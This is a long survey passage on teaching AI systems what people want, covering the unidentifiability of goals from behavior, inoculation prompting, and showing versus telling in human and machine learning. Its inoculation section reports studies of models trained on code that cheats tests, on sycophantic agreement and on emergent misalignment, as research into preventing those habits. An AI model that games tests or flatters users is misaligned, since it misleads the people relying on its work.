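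Suppose the shortest program for the worker's behavior is 10,000 bits long, a degenerate explanation takes 10,100 bits, and a sensible one takes 10,500. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so the degenerate explanation would be 2⁴⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. Since both fit the behavior perfectly, no observation of it would change this ratio.

The fourth step is an argument rather than a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann point to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's shopping has to include how much of each price was due to the bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, within and between cultures,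 and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Behavior alone doesn't determine whose judgment of irrationality to use.

Simplicity would not be enough to identify a person's goal even if goals make behavior easier to describe. "Be quick and keep off wet floors" is shorter than a list of every route the waiter would take. If the shortest program for a person's behavior already works by calculating what the person wants and how they fall short of it, a sensible explanation need not be longer than a degenerate one. But this would only make the sensible, degenerate and reversed explanations equally short.

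Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three in the table, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly. The result depends on the programming language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but they would already need to know which explanation was sensible.

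### Assumptions about mistakes

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example is that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, which rules out the perfectly anti-rational worker. Another is that an act someone immediately reverses was probably a slip.

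Learning what people want is therefore still possible under the theorem, but the learner needs some assumptions about mistakes, and a perfect fit to behavior won't show whether those assumptions are right. An assistant that files invoices can safely enough assume that the worker usually picks the intended folder. A similar assumption is less safe for a system that advises people on saving or dieting, where many people regularly do things they later regret.

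One approach is to list possible biases and infer them together with the person's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. A common formula for hyperbolic discounting divides a reward's value by one plus the delay, here in days.

Suppose a worker can either spend Thursday afternoon double-checking overseas invoices, which brings 10 points on Friday, or go home early, which brings 6 points on Thursday.

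| Deciding on... | Value of checking | Value of going home | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 / 5 = 2 | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | check |
| Thursday | 10 / 2 = 5 | 6 / 1 = 6 | go home |

Every Monday the worker reserves Thursday afternoon for checking, but when Thursday comes, goes home instead. An assistant that expects only random errors will conclude from the skipped checks that the worker doesn't care about them. An assistant that knows about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, can explain both the reservations and the early departures. But it still has to assume that the worker would want it to act on Monday's preference.

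A list of biases may omit the one that matters, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. One version of their system assumes that people are nearly rational. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behavior of someone who makes systematic errors, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try. Another version learns the planner from tasks where the goal is known and assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks. For example, if the company has a written rule for travel receipts, the assistant can see how the worker departs from it and expect similar errors with invoices.

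Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that she is behind.

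Alice acts the same way in both cases, but her calculation differs. Someone who could read her reasoning like a computer program would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she stayed in because her chances were good or because they were bad. But they would first need to know which part of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is hard to work out when the program is a human brain.

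### Asking for the flaw

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a language model the flaws in its example answers along with everything else. If nearly every answer has a flaw, removing the flawed ones would leave little to train on.

Two October 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, propose changing the requests and leaving the answers as they are. The prompt explicitly asks for the flaw during training, but not when people later use the model. Like "Woops!", the added request gives the model a reason for the flaw other than "this is how to answer".

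Wichers and colleagues tested it in four settings:

| Training answers | Unwanted lesson | Added request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| code that passes only the test shown | cheat on tests | write code that fails on other inputs | two of four requests left the model better at the task than before training |
| restaurant ratings that are high whenever a review mentions ambiance | mentioning ambiance means a high rating | rate such reviews higher | the best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
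| praise for users whose math is always right | agree with every user | behave as if the user's solution is correct | most such requests reduced agreement with wrong answers |
| persuasive but toxic replies on Reddit | be toxic | write a mean reply | four of five requests reduced toxicity more than a safety instruction at test time did |

The first result is striking because every training answer cheated. A model can apparently learn from such answers to write working Python and follow instructions without learning to cheat by default.

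The exact wording matters. In the math setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Requests unrelated to the flaw, such as not to write in another programming language, worked much less well than relevant ones. The more a request made the model show the flaw before training, the better it generally worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the model ignored all the requests to cheat before training, so the test couldn't help to choose between them.

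Tan and colleagues showed that the method can separate two habits that always occur together. They trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

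They also used the method against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrow examples. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. One dataset contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so the method can work even when the training answers are harmless. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), strong inoculation reduced the rate of emergent misalignment in three models from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent.

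The person writing the prompt has to know what the flaw is. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen points out that the best requests in the study he co-authored with Wichers and colleagues were quite specific, which requires knowing how the model will cheat. The general "evil assistant" prompt worked for Tan and colleagues, but they were trying to prevent a general kind of misbehavior.

### Explaining the flaw away

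Tan and colleagues suggest that requesting a flaw in the prompt makes it less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model gives a Spanish answer to an English question a probability of 2 percent. The loss for Spanish starts at −log 0.02 = 3.9, and the model can reduce it by speaking Spanish everywhere. If the prompt says "You always speak in Spanish" and the probability is already 95 percent, the loss is only 0.05. The model then has very little left to learn about Spanish, but it can still learn to write in capitals.

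An experiment with invented associations supports this. The researchers first trained a model to write in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before. The wording was the same both times, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned to expect from it.

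Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away" and describe it with a formula. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before training, $x$ the original prompt, $y$ an answer, and $P_u$ a request for the flaw $u$. The request works as an explanation if

$$\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, P_u)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \approx c_u(x, y)^{\lambda}$$

Here $c_u(x,y)$ scores how clearly the answer shows the flaw, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The left side is the factor by which the request raises the answer's probability. If this factor matches the flaw's contribution to the training signal, the request can account for the flaw, and the model can learn from whatever remains. Similarly, once the wet floor explains the waiter's detour, there is less reason to think that the waiter likes the view.

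If this account is right, other methods that remove the flaw's contribution should also work. Bhalla and colleagues added unwanted traits, such as overconfidence and excessive formality, to 5 percent of a model's training data. They compared inoculation with three alternatives: shifting the model's internal activations toward the trait during training, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, and filtering out the words that expressed it. All four methods substantially reduced the traits, though filtering was less reliable for traits that affected a whole answer.

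### A different prompt at test time

Results from inoculation prompting may be confounded because the model is trained with one prompt and tested with another. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke argue that a model can tie everything it learns to a fixed prompt, including the behavior its trainers wanted. Removing the prompt would then weaken the unwanted behavior for the same reason it weakens everything else the model learned.

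In several of the seven setups tested, even an irrelevant sentence in the training prompts suppressed some of what the model had learned. Rewording the inoculation request many times, so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed phrase, restored more of the wanted behavior but often brought back some of the flaw.

This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant prompts did much worse than relevant ones in both original papers. Riché and Warncke agree that inoculation has an effect of its own, but they can't say how much of the total it accounts for. The share seems to vary a lot between setups.

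Suppressing a mistake also doesn't teach the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) used math problems like those of Wichers and colleagues, but rebuilt them so that models couldn't use a shortcut to succeed. The inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. This makes sense if every user in the training data was right, because the models then never saw a correction.

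### A few clean examples

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both problems by adding examples of the wanted behavior without the flaw. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, assumes that most answers show both but that a small share, 5 percent in their main tests, are clean:

1. Each flawed answer gets a prompt that requests the flaw, such as "You give reckless financial advice."
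2. The clean answers get many different prompts that don't. Some are neutral, some are unrelated facts, some ask for careful advice, and some tell the model not to follow the request for reckless advice.
3. Training repeats the clean answers until they make up 25 percent of the examples.

The model's training thus includes examples where the wanted behavior continues when nobody asks for the flaw. In the ten-invoice example, this is like watching the worker handle a few more Lima invoices with plenty of time and no distractions.

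The researchers tested six pairs of traits, including French with capital letters and technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice. Compared with ordinary inoculation, the flaw appeared less often in all six when prompts didn't request it, and the models kept more of the wanted behavior on average. Repeating the clean answers explained only part of the improvement, since ordinary inoculation with the same repetitions still did worse. All three setups with harmful advice also produced less emergent misalignment.

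The model still produced the flaw when asked for it. Replacing up to half of the flawed answers with clean ones, while keeping the request in the prompt, reduced this behavior roughly in proportion but didn't eliminate it.

Someone also has to decide which answers are clean, which again requires recognizing mistakes. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some examples, labeling flawed answers as clean made the flaw appear much more often, while labeling clean answers as flawed had little effect. Treating a doubtful answer as flawed is therefore safer. But they chose the mislabeled examples at random, so the labeling errors were like slips. A real filter might miss the same subtle flaw every time, and the model would then learn that flaw from the examples labeled clean.

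## Showing and telling compared in people

A worker who only demonstrates the filing rule needs many invoices and may also teach habits and mistakes. Saying "put every overseas invoice in Review" takes a few seconds and picks out one of the 256 possible rules, but it works only if the assistant knows what the worker means by "overseas" and can tell which invoices qualify. Researchers have asked people to teach the same thing by showing or by telling to find out when each method works better.

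### A game with eight kinds of object

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people online to play a collecting game. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, so there were eight kinds. Some kinds earned a point and the others lost one, but only the teacher could see which. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to collect objects. The teacher then either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. At the end, the learner said what each kind was worth.

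The rules had three levels of complexity, based on how many times the shortest description has to mention a feature:

| Mentions | Example of a rule for good objects | Advantage of telling (odds of a correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangles | 1.2 times |
| 4 | solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes | 2.3 times |
| 6 | blue shapes except solid triangles, and solid pink squares | 3.6 times |

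The last column follows from the statistical model that Sumers and colleagues fitted to the 208 pairs who finished. For example, multiplying the odds by 3.6 would raise a learner's chance of a correct answer from 60 to 84 percent. Learners did worse on complex rules with either method, but the decline was much steeper for those who watched.

A replay shows which objects the teacher collects, but not why. Suppose the rule is "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the teacher collects a solid pink triangle and a solid pink square. A learner who prefers simple rules may conclude that pink is good and then lose points by collecting hollow pink shapes. Learners who watched replays tended to infer simpler rules than those who received messages, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Some teachers may also have simplified the rule on purpose, since a rough version still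 earns points.

### When the teacher can't see the colors

Messages like "filled pink shapes" rely on both people seeing the same features. In a second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their shape, color or fill. The learners still saw all three features.

Teaching by chat suffered badly when teachers could not see the objects' features. These teachers wrote things like "first 3 positive" or "top left the top 2 are negative", which left learners to work out what those objects had in common. They sent more text than teachers who could see the features, but conveyed less. Even with the simplest rules, their learners scored lower than learners who watched replays. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, which gives a learner more information than a replay but is a lot of work.

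Teachers could play well without the features, so hiding them made little difference to demonstrations. In 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations, the teacher got the highest score possible on that level. With the more complex of the experiment's two rules, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but their learners found it hard.

The results therefore compare language with the demonstrations people naturally give in this game, which may be far from the best possible. A teacher playing for points will head for a corner where all five objects are good, so the learner doesn't see the teacher avoid a bad object that would have been easy to collect. Better demonstrations might narrow the gap, since people can choose examples to rule out misunderstandings. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* that such examples taught better than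 random valid ones.

An earlier study, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a similar game in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, triangles were worth nothing and squares were bad, while color showed how good or bad. The researchers also had some people play alone, which shows how much the teaching was worth:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
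| alone, with the values visible | 168 |
| taught by demonstration, teacher can't see shapes and colors | 105 |
| taught by chat, teacher sees everything | 100 |
| taught by demonstration, teacher sees everything | 98 |
| taught by chat, teacher can't see shapes and colors | 59 |
| alone, with the values hidden | 59 |

Without a shared view, chatting with a teacher was no better than having no teacher. With a shared view, chat and demonstrations led to similar scores but different knowledge. Learners who watched demonstrations had a stronger preference for circles in general. Only learners whose chat teachers could see the colors gave enough weight to the best combination, such as pink circles. A learner watching a demonstration might see the teacher collect three circles and score 18, without seeing that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2.

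Chat also had a weakness, because it depended more than demonstrations do on the teacher remembering everything worth saying. Many teachers named the best objects immediately but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

Teachers in the 2020 game knew their own points wouldn't count, so they could have collected a worthless object to make its value clear. Most still played for the highest score, unlike the teachers who walked in circles on safe tiles to show which colors were safe. The eight-second limit may have discouraged such detours.

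### Starting without words

People come to these games already knowing words like "pink". *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tested whether telling has an advantage without a ready-made vocabulary. Each teacher and student was a small neural network. Each color and shape had a value that only the teacher knew, and the student had to pick the best of three objects. Some teachers could send ten symbols from a set of 80 that had no meaning at first. Others could send two demonstrations, each showing the teacher's choice from three objects. Each pair trained together on 128,000 games, during which the symbols acquired meaning.

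The researchers then tested the pairs on new sets of values. Demonstrations worked better with three colors and three shapes, but symbols worked better with more colors and shapes, up to six of each. The number of possible demonstrations grows very quickly as features are added, while the number of general facts worth conveying, such as "red is good", grows more slowly.

Demonstrations may have had an advantage in the easiest game because there was too little to practice on. There are only 36 ways to assign the values to three colors and three shapes. Pairs using demonstrations and pairs using symbols did about equally well on the assignments used in training, but the symbols didn't carry over as well to the rest. With six colors and six shapes, there are 518,400 possible assignments.

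Yu and colleagues also trained less competent teachers by giving them fewer sets of values to learn from. When teachers trained on 5 percent of the possible sets, students who received demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received symbols still performed well above chance. These teachers used only two different messages, so each message must have conveyed something broad, perhaps "red and blue are good". But the students trained on the same reduced material, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a poor teacher.

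### Passing on a concept, mistakes included

In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), each teacher first had to learn a rule by clicking on 50 pictures of creatures to find out which belonged to an invented species. The teacher then explained the species to a student in an online chat, where the student could ask questions. Finally, both sorted the same 50 new pictures. The study covered 50 rules, from a single feature to combinations such as "purple petals or thorns".

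The students had seen no labeled examples, but they were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. The chat also took 57 seconds less than the teachers' study of the examples, though the teachers spent part of their study time clicking through all 50 pictures.

Students also picked up their teachers' errors. On average, students sorted 11.1 of the 50 pictures differently from their own teacher, compared with 13.5 for someone else's teacher of the same concept. Telling conveys the rule as the teacher understands it. A student who had seen the original examples could have noticed that the teacher's rule didn't fit them.

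When students did much worse than their teachers, usually a few of the teachers had described the feature oddly. One described bugs without wings as "like a worm", and another described thorns as "sharp edge branches". A student who reads such a description has to guess what the teacher was looking at, much as if the teacher had only pointed.

Most of the messages about the concepts were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", or used words like "all" and "some". In *How many observations is one generic worth?*, Tessler, Bridgers and Tenenbaum measured how many examples it takes to match one general statement. In their experiment, a scientist on another planet introduced unfamiliar things, such as a bird called a fep. The scientist either said "Feps have white wings" or presented one to four white-winged feps, deliberately or by accident. The 347 participants included in the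 analysis then estimated the chance that another fep would have white wings.

The general statement had about the same effect as three or four deliberate examples, and even four accidental examples did not clearly match it. The statement may have had an advantage partly because it named the feature, while "Look at this" does not specify which feature to look at. But in a second experiment, the scientist also named the feature in each example, and the statement still produced a stronger generalization than one deliberate example.

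A stronger generalization can be less accurate. If only half of all feps have white wings, a learner who hears the statement will be further from the truth than one who sees a single bird and guesses 50 percent.

### Striking stone

Each of these tasks has rules that fit easily into a sentence. Making a stone tool is different, because a person can know exactly what to do and still fail to do it. Researchers studying the origins of language have taught people to strike sharp flakes from flint, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago.

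In the largest of these studies, *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015), 184 people had five minutes to learn. Each method in the table adds something to the one above it. The figures are estimates for the first pupil in a series, whose tutor was a trained experimenter.

| What the pupil had | Usable flakes made | Strikes that produced one |
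|---|---|---|
| the tutor's finished flakes | 15.8 | 3% |
| a view of the tutor at work | 18.3 | 4% |
| a tutor who slowed down and adjusted the pupil's grip | 19.6 | 6% |
| gestures too | 21.7 | 7% |
| speech too | 25.2 | 10% |

Watching alone barely helped. The blow is fast, and it is hard to see where the hammerstone lands or at what angle the edge lies. Tutors who could talk discussed the "platform angle", and Morgan and colleagues suggest that such labels help by breaking the task into parts and identifying the important ones. A pupil can learn from a label which feature of the demonstration is essential, though not the physical skill of striking.

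Each pupil then taught the next, and the benefits of teaching faded until, by the fifth person, the methods led to similar results. Pupils passed on correct advice about the edge of the stone for longer than correct advice about the angle. Morgan and colleagues think that more time to practice would have preserved the benefits, and that watching might also have helped more over a longer period.

Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, distinguished knowing the method from having the skill. They taught 30 beginners to turn the stone over after each flake and strike the scar the flake had left. The beginners first worked alongside an expert and then alone. This table shows what share of their flakes followed the method. The expert's share was 93 percent.

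| Taught by | With the expert | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| watching | 6% | 2% |
| gesture | 59% | 5% |
| speech | 80% | 53% |

The three groups made about the same number of flakes, between 341 and 357, but those who only watched needed more than twice as many strikes as those taught with speech. Most of the people who only watched seem to have understood that they should make flakes, but not that there was a rule about where to strike next. The gesture group could follow the method while the expert guided them, but almost completely stopped using it when the expert left. With ten people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the large contrast between 5 and 53 percent suggests that words gave people a rule they could remember and apply on their own.

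In both studies, the pupils who heard speech could also watch. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) tested speech without gesture on some of its 71 learners. This group made an average of 3.3 usable flakes, compared with 5.8 for those taught by gesture, 5.6 for those taught by both and 4.3 for those who received no instruction. On all four measures of skill, speech alone was significantly worse than gesture and no better than no instruction. The learners also rated speech alone lower as a way of teaching.

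Cataldo and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding speech to gesture. They argue that Morgan and colleagues' data don't show one either when each measure is taken separately, but Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence of an improvement across their six measures together. Both samples are small enough that either view could be right. Only 11 of Cataldo and colleagues' learners received both speech and gesture, though they had the best average on three of the four measures. Morgan and colleagues had only six series of pupils for each method.

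Two earlier studies of more advanced stone tools also found that speech made no difference to the quality of the finished tools. But in one, pupils who heard speech copied the instructor's technique more accurately, although they lacked the skill to carry it out well. This fits the results from Lombao and colleagues. Words can help a lot when the lesson contains a rule, such as which side to strike next, but they help much less when the difficulty lies in the strike itself. Demonstration remains common in music, dance, cooking, sports and surgery, as Sumers and colleagues point out, even though these fields have large vocabularies.

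### When to show and when to tell

The office worker's rule might be "every overseas invoice except those from Peru". Stating the exception takes four words. If 5 percent of overseas invoices come from Peru, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 demonstrations with overseas invoices won't include a Peruvian one. An assistant that prefers simple rules will then file Peruvian invoices with the rest. If the demonstrations include a single Peruvian invoice that goes elsewhere, the assistant may take it for a mistake. Stating a rule helps more when the rule is further from what the learner would expect.

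If the rule is "every overseas invoice", the assistant's preference for simple rules helps, and a few varied demonstrations may be enough. Showing may even be safer than telling if the worker and the assistant describe invoices differently. Suppose the worker thinks of certain suppliers as "the slow ones", while the assistant has only dates and amounts. The assistant can't interpret that phrase, but after watching the worker sort 30 invoices, it may notice that the ones in Review all took more than 60 days to arrive. This works only if the assistant's records include the dates, just as demonstrations in the collecting games worked for teachers who couldn't see the colors because the learners could.

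People can also use the same word without noticing that they disagree about what it means, for example whether "overseas" covers the domestic branch of a foreign company. One invoice from such a branch, shown with the worker's decision, would settle the question.

Some evidence supports combining showing and telling. In Tessler and colleagues' first experiment, people generalized more strongly from a statement with one example than from the statement alone. Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that teachers should first demonstrate the general behavior and then correct specific errors in words. They didn't test this, since each teacher could use only one method and the messages went only one way. In an ordinary lesson, the learner could try the task after the demonstration, and the teacher would then know which mistakes to talk about.

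## Showing and telling compared in machines

An office worker who uses a language model to file invoices can state the rule in the prompt, give some filed invoices as examples, or do both. Older models often needed examples to identify the task. Newer ones follow clear instructions much better, so examples may add less than they used to.

### Examples on top of an instruction

*FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 openly released models that accept both images and text. The questions covered nine skills, such as counting objects and working out what a pronoun refers to, and each question offered two to four possible answers. The prompts contained zero, four or eight solved examples. Instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned on instructions and suitable responses, gained little from the examples, and some did slightly worse. Base models, which haven't had this training,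 gained much more, with double-digit improvements for some.

In FEWMMBENCH, examples similar to the question worked no better than random ones, and eight examples worked no better than four. Zhao and Yu, however, found that similar images made a model much better at identifying birds. The results may differ because a similar bird photo can supply the name the model needs, whereas the questions in FEWMMBENCH already listed the possible answers.

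In mathematics, examples can appear more useful than they are. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that standard grading software took the last number in a response as the answer, and often misread answers in the marked box that the prompt asked for. The solved examples ended with a phrase like "So the answer is", which led models to finish in a way the software could read. After the researchers corrected the grading, recent models usually did at least as well with the instruction alone as with examples.

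Example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, helped more than ordinary ones but rarely beat the plain instruction. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models were mostly ignoring the examples. Older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, did solve more problems when given worked solutions.

Examples still help some newer models with difficult logic problems. The last column of this table from *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is for examples with irrelevant facts added and the statements shuffled. The reasoning and answers in those examples were still correct.

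| Model | No examples | 8 ordinary examples | 8 examples with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Ordinary examples added 17 points for one model and slightly lowered the scores of two others. Every example included worked reasoning, so the gain may have come from showing the model how to reason rather than from making the task clearer.

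### Correct examples that mislead

Qiu and colleagues found a much larger effect in a simpler task. They gave models 32 labeled film reviews and explicitly told them to do sentiment analysis and answer only "positive" or "negative". The researchers then edited the reviews to reverse their meaning and updated the labels. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say...", with the label "negative".

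When all 32 examples were edited, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2 to 66.0 percent, even though every edited example was correct and the instruction hadn't changed. Some models did worse than with no examples. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected.

When the researchers replaced reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell only a little, so the models hadn't simply lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model infers more from examples than the task, including what sort of cases to expect and which features to rely on. After many reviews with positive words in negative sentences, it may start to treat positive words as a sign of a negative review.

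Something similar could happen in the office. Suppose the worker says "put overseas invoices in Review" and gives 32 examples, all involving suppliers with misleading names, such as a Paris Bakery in Texas. The assistant could conclude that a foreign-sounding name means a domestic supplier, and it would then get the ordinary cases wrong even though the instruction and the examples were right.

The order of the reviews mattered too, at least for Llama-2-7B. With 28 edited reviews and four ordinary ones in random order, it scored 73 percent. When the four ordinary reviews came first, farthest from the question, it scored 58 percent.

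### What an example can add

Examples are most useful for things the instruction leaves open. Suppose the worker asks a model to attach a short note to each invoice in Review. "Short" could mean five words or fifty, and the instruction doesn't mention the tone, the date format or whether the amount comes first. One sample note shows the model all of this, including details the worker wouldn't have thought to specify.

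The sample also contains incidental features. If it begins "Second reminder", the model may start every note that way. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that the simple solutions in the examples could likewise lead an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral to oversimplify its own reasoning.

An example can also narrow down an ambiguous request, such as one for each country's "main city". *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which the examples "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only "largest city".

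Tong and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the effect of an instruction's wording generally shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. Careless wording therefore matters less if many examples follow the request. The result doesn't hold if the prompt attaches different wrong instructions to different examples.

Stating a rule works clearly better than demonstrating it when the rule contradicts what the model learned in training. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of mathematics and either states the change or leaves the model to infer it from examples. Qwen2.5 72B answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly when told the rule without any examples, but only 51.3 percent when it had to infer the rule, even with 512 examples. Excluding questions whose usual answer was still correct lowered the score from examples to 44.1 percent. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which reason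 before answering, improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then leveled off.

### How many examples is a description worth?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, compare examples with descriptions on a simple task. The learner predicts a number from $d$ features, each with an unknown weight. For instance, it might predict how long an invoice will take to review from five facts about it. An example gives the features and the result, with some noise. A description gives an estimate of each weight. The description's precision, $c$, is one divided by the variance of each estimate's error.

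If the learner knows almost nothing else, its expected error is $d/c$ with the description alone and $d/(t-d-1)$ with $t$ examples alone. The two are equal when

$$t = c + d + 1$$

With five features and a precision of 10, the description is worth 16 examples. With a precision of 100, it is worth 106.

This assumes the description is definitely about the right task. An instruction might be out of date or meant for a different department. In the paper's main illustration, if there is a 10 percent chance of this, the description alone is worth fewer than five examples, however precise it is. The learner can't tell whether the description applies, so it can't safely rely on the details.

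Examples can help settle that. Once the learner has seen 100 examples, the same doubtful description, with a precision of 100, is worth another 83.5 examples. The value of a description that covers only three of the five weights also rises, from about three examples at the start to 44 after those 100, because the examples fill in the weights it left out.

Language models don't always use descriptions this well. Nguyen and colleagues stated in the prompt how precise and reliable the descriptions were, then compared each model's predictions with the ideal ones. Every model made far too little use of very precise descriptions when it answered without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal when they reasoned first. The three models tested on descriptions that were sometimes wrong also relied on a description less when the examples contradicted it. Comparing instructions with examples can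 therefore give different results for the same model depending on whether it reasons first.

### Asking instead of waiting

A model can also ask the user what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when they thought stealing bread was acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions in new cases. Some of the 388 participants wrote a prompt or labeled examples instead of answering questions.

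Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the prompts people wrote themselves in all three areas, though the improvement wasn't always significant. One reason is that people didn't always know their own rule. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then later accepted one ending in .edu. A question about a particular address could have revealed this exception.

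### "Open it like this"

Some intentions are hard to put into words at all. El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto (2026), in *Just Like This*, built a system for designing moving objects in a 3D scene by speaking, pointing and gesturing. A user can point at a gate and say "put a door here, opening like this" while sweeping a hand through the air. The system then works as follows:

1. It records the path of the palm and fits a circle to it. The center suggests where the hinge should be, the arc how far the door should open, and the timing how fast.
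2. It compares the hand's net turn with its total travel. A hand that turns 75 degrees and stops has 75 degrees of each. If it then comes back, the net turn is about zero and the total is 150 degrees, which suggests a door that opens and closes.
3. A language model combines these measurements with the user's words and the scene. The same arc could show how a door opens or where a bird flies.
4. The system shows a moving preview, which the user can accept or change by saying something like "slower".

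The user's words help the system decide which features of the movement matter, much as a short instruction did for the robot arm in *Masked IRL*. The preview also helps, because a user who only meant to lower their hand could produce a record that looks like a door closing.

Twelve people used the system to recreate a door, a flock of birds and a waving flag. They saw each target as an animation with no verbal description, and had about three minutes per task. They reported finishing 47 percent of tasks with speech alone, 69 percent with speech and pointing, and 89 percent when they could also demonstrate movements and show sizes with two hands. The difference was largest for the door, which three people finished with speech alone and all 12 with the full system.

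"Finished" meant that the participant was satisfied. None of 14 measures of how closely the results matched the targets showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The full system's advantage over speech and pointing was also not significant, and people demonstrated a movement in only 21 percent of their turns with it. The study therefore supports combining speech with hand input, but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from demonstrations of movement. Presenting the targets as silent animations made the task harder for people who had only words.

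The system could ask for a demonstration when a request was unclear, for example by saying, "Show me with your hand how this door should open." When it asked a question and people could use all the inputs, 93 percent of their next turns included pointing, a size or a movement.

### The same cheese, different values

Examples and explanations can also be combined in training. AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They then fine-tune the models on conversations that follow these documents. The conversations show the behavior but may not make the principle behind it clear.

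*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between training on general text and fine-tuning on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on many AI-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

The first experiment used opinions about cheese. The example conversations expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B was trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. Both copies were then trained on the same cheese conversations.

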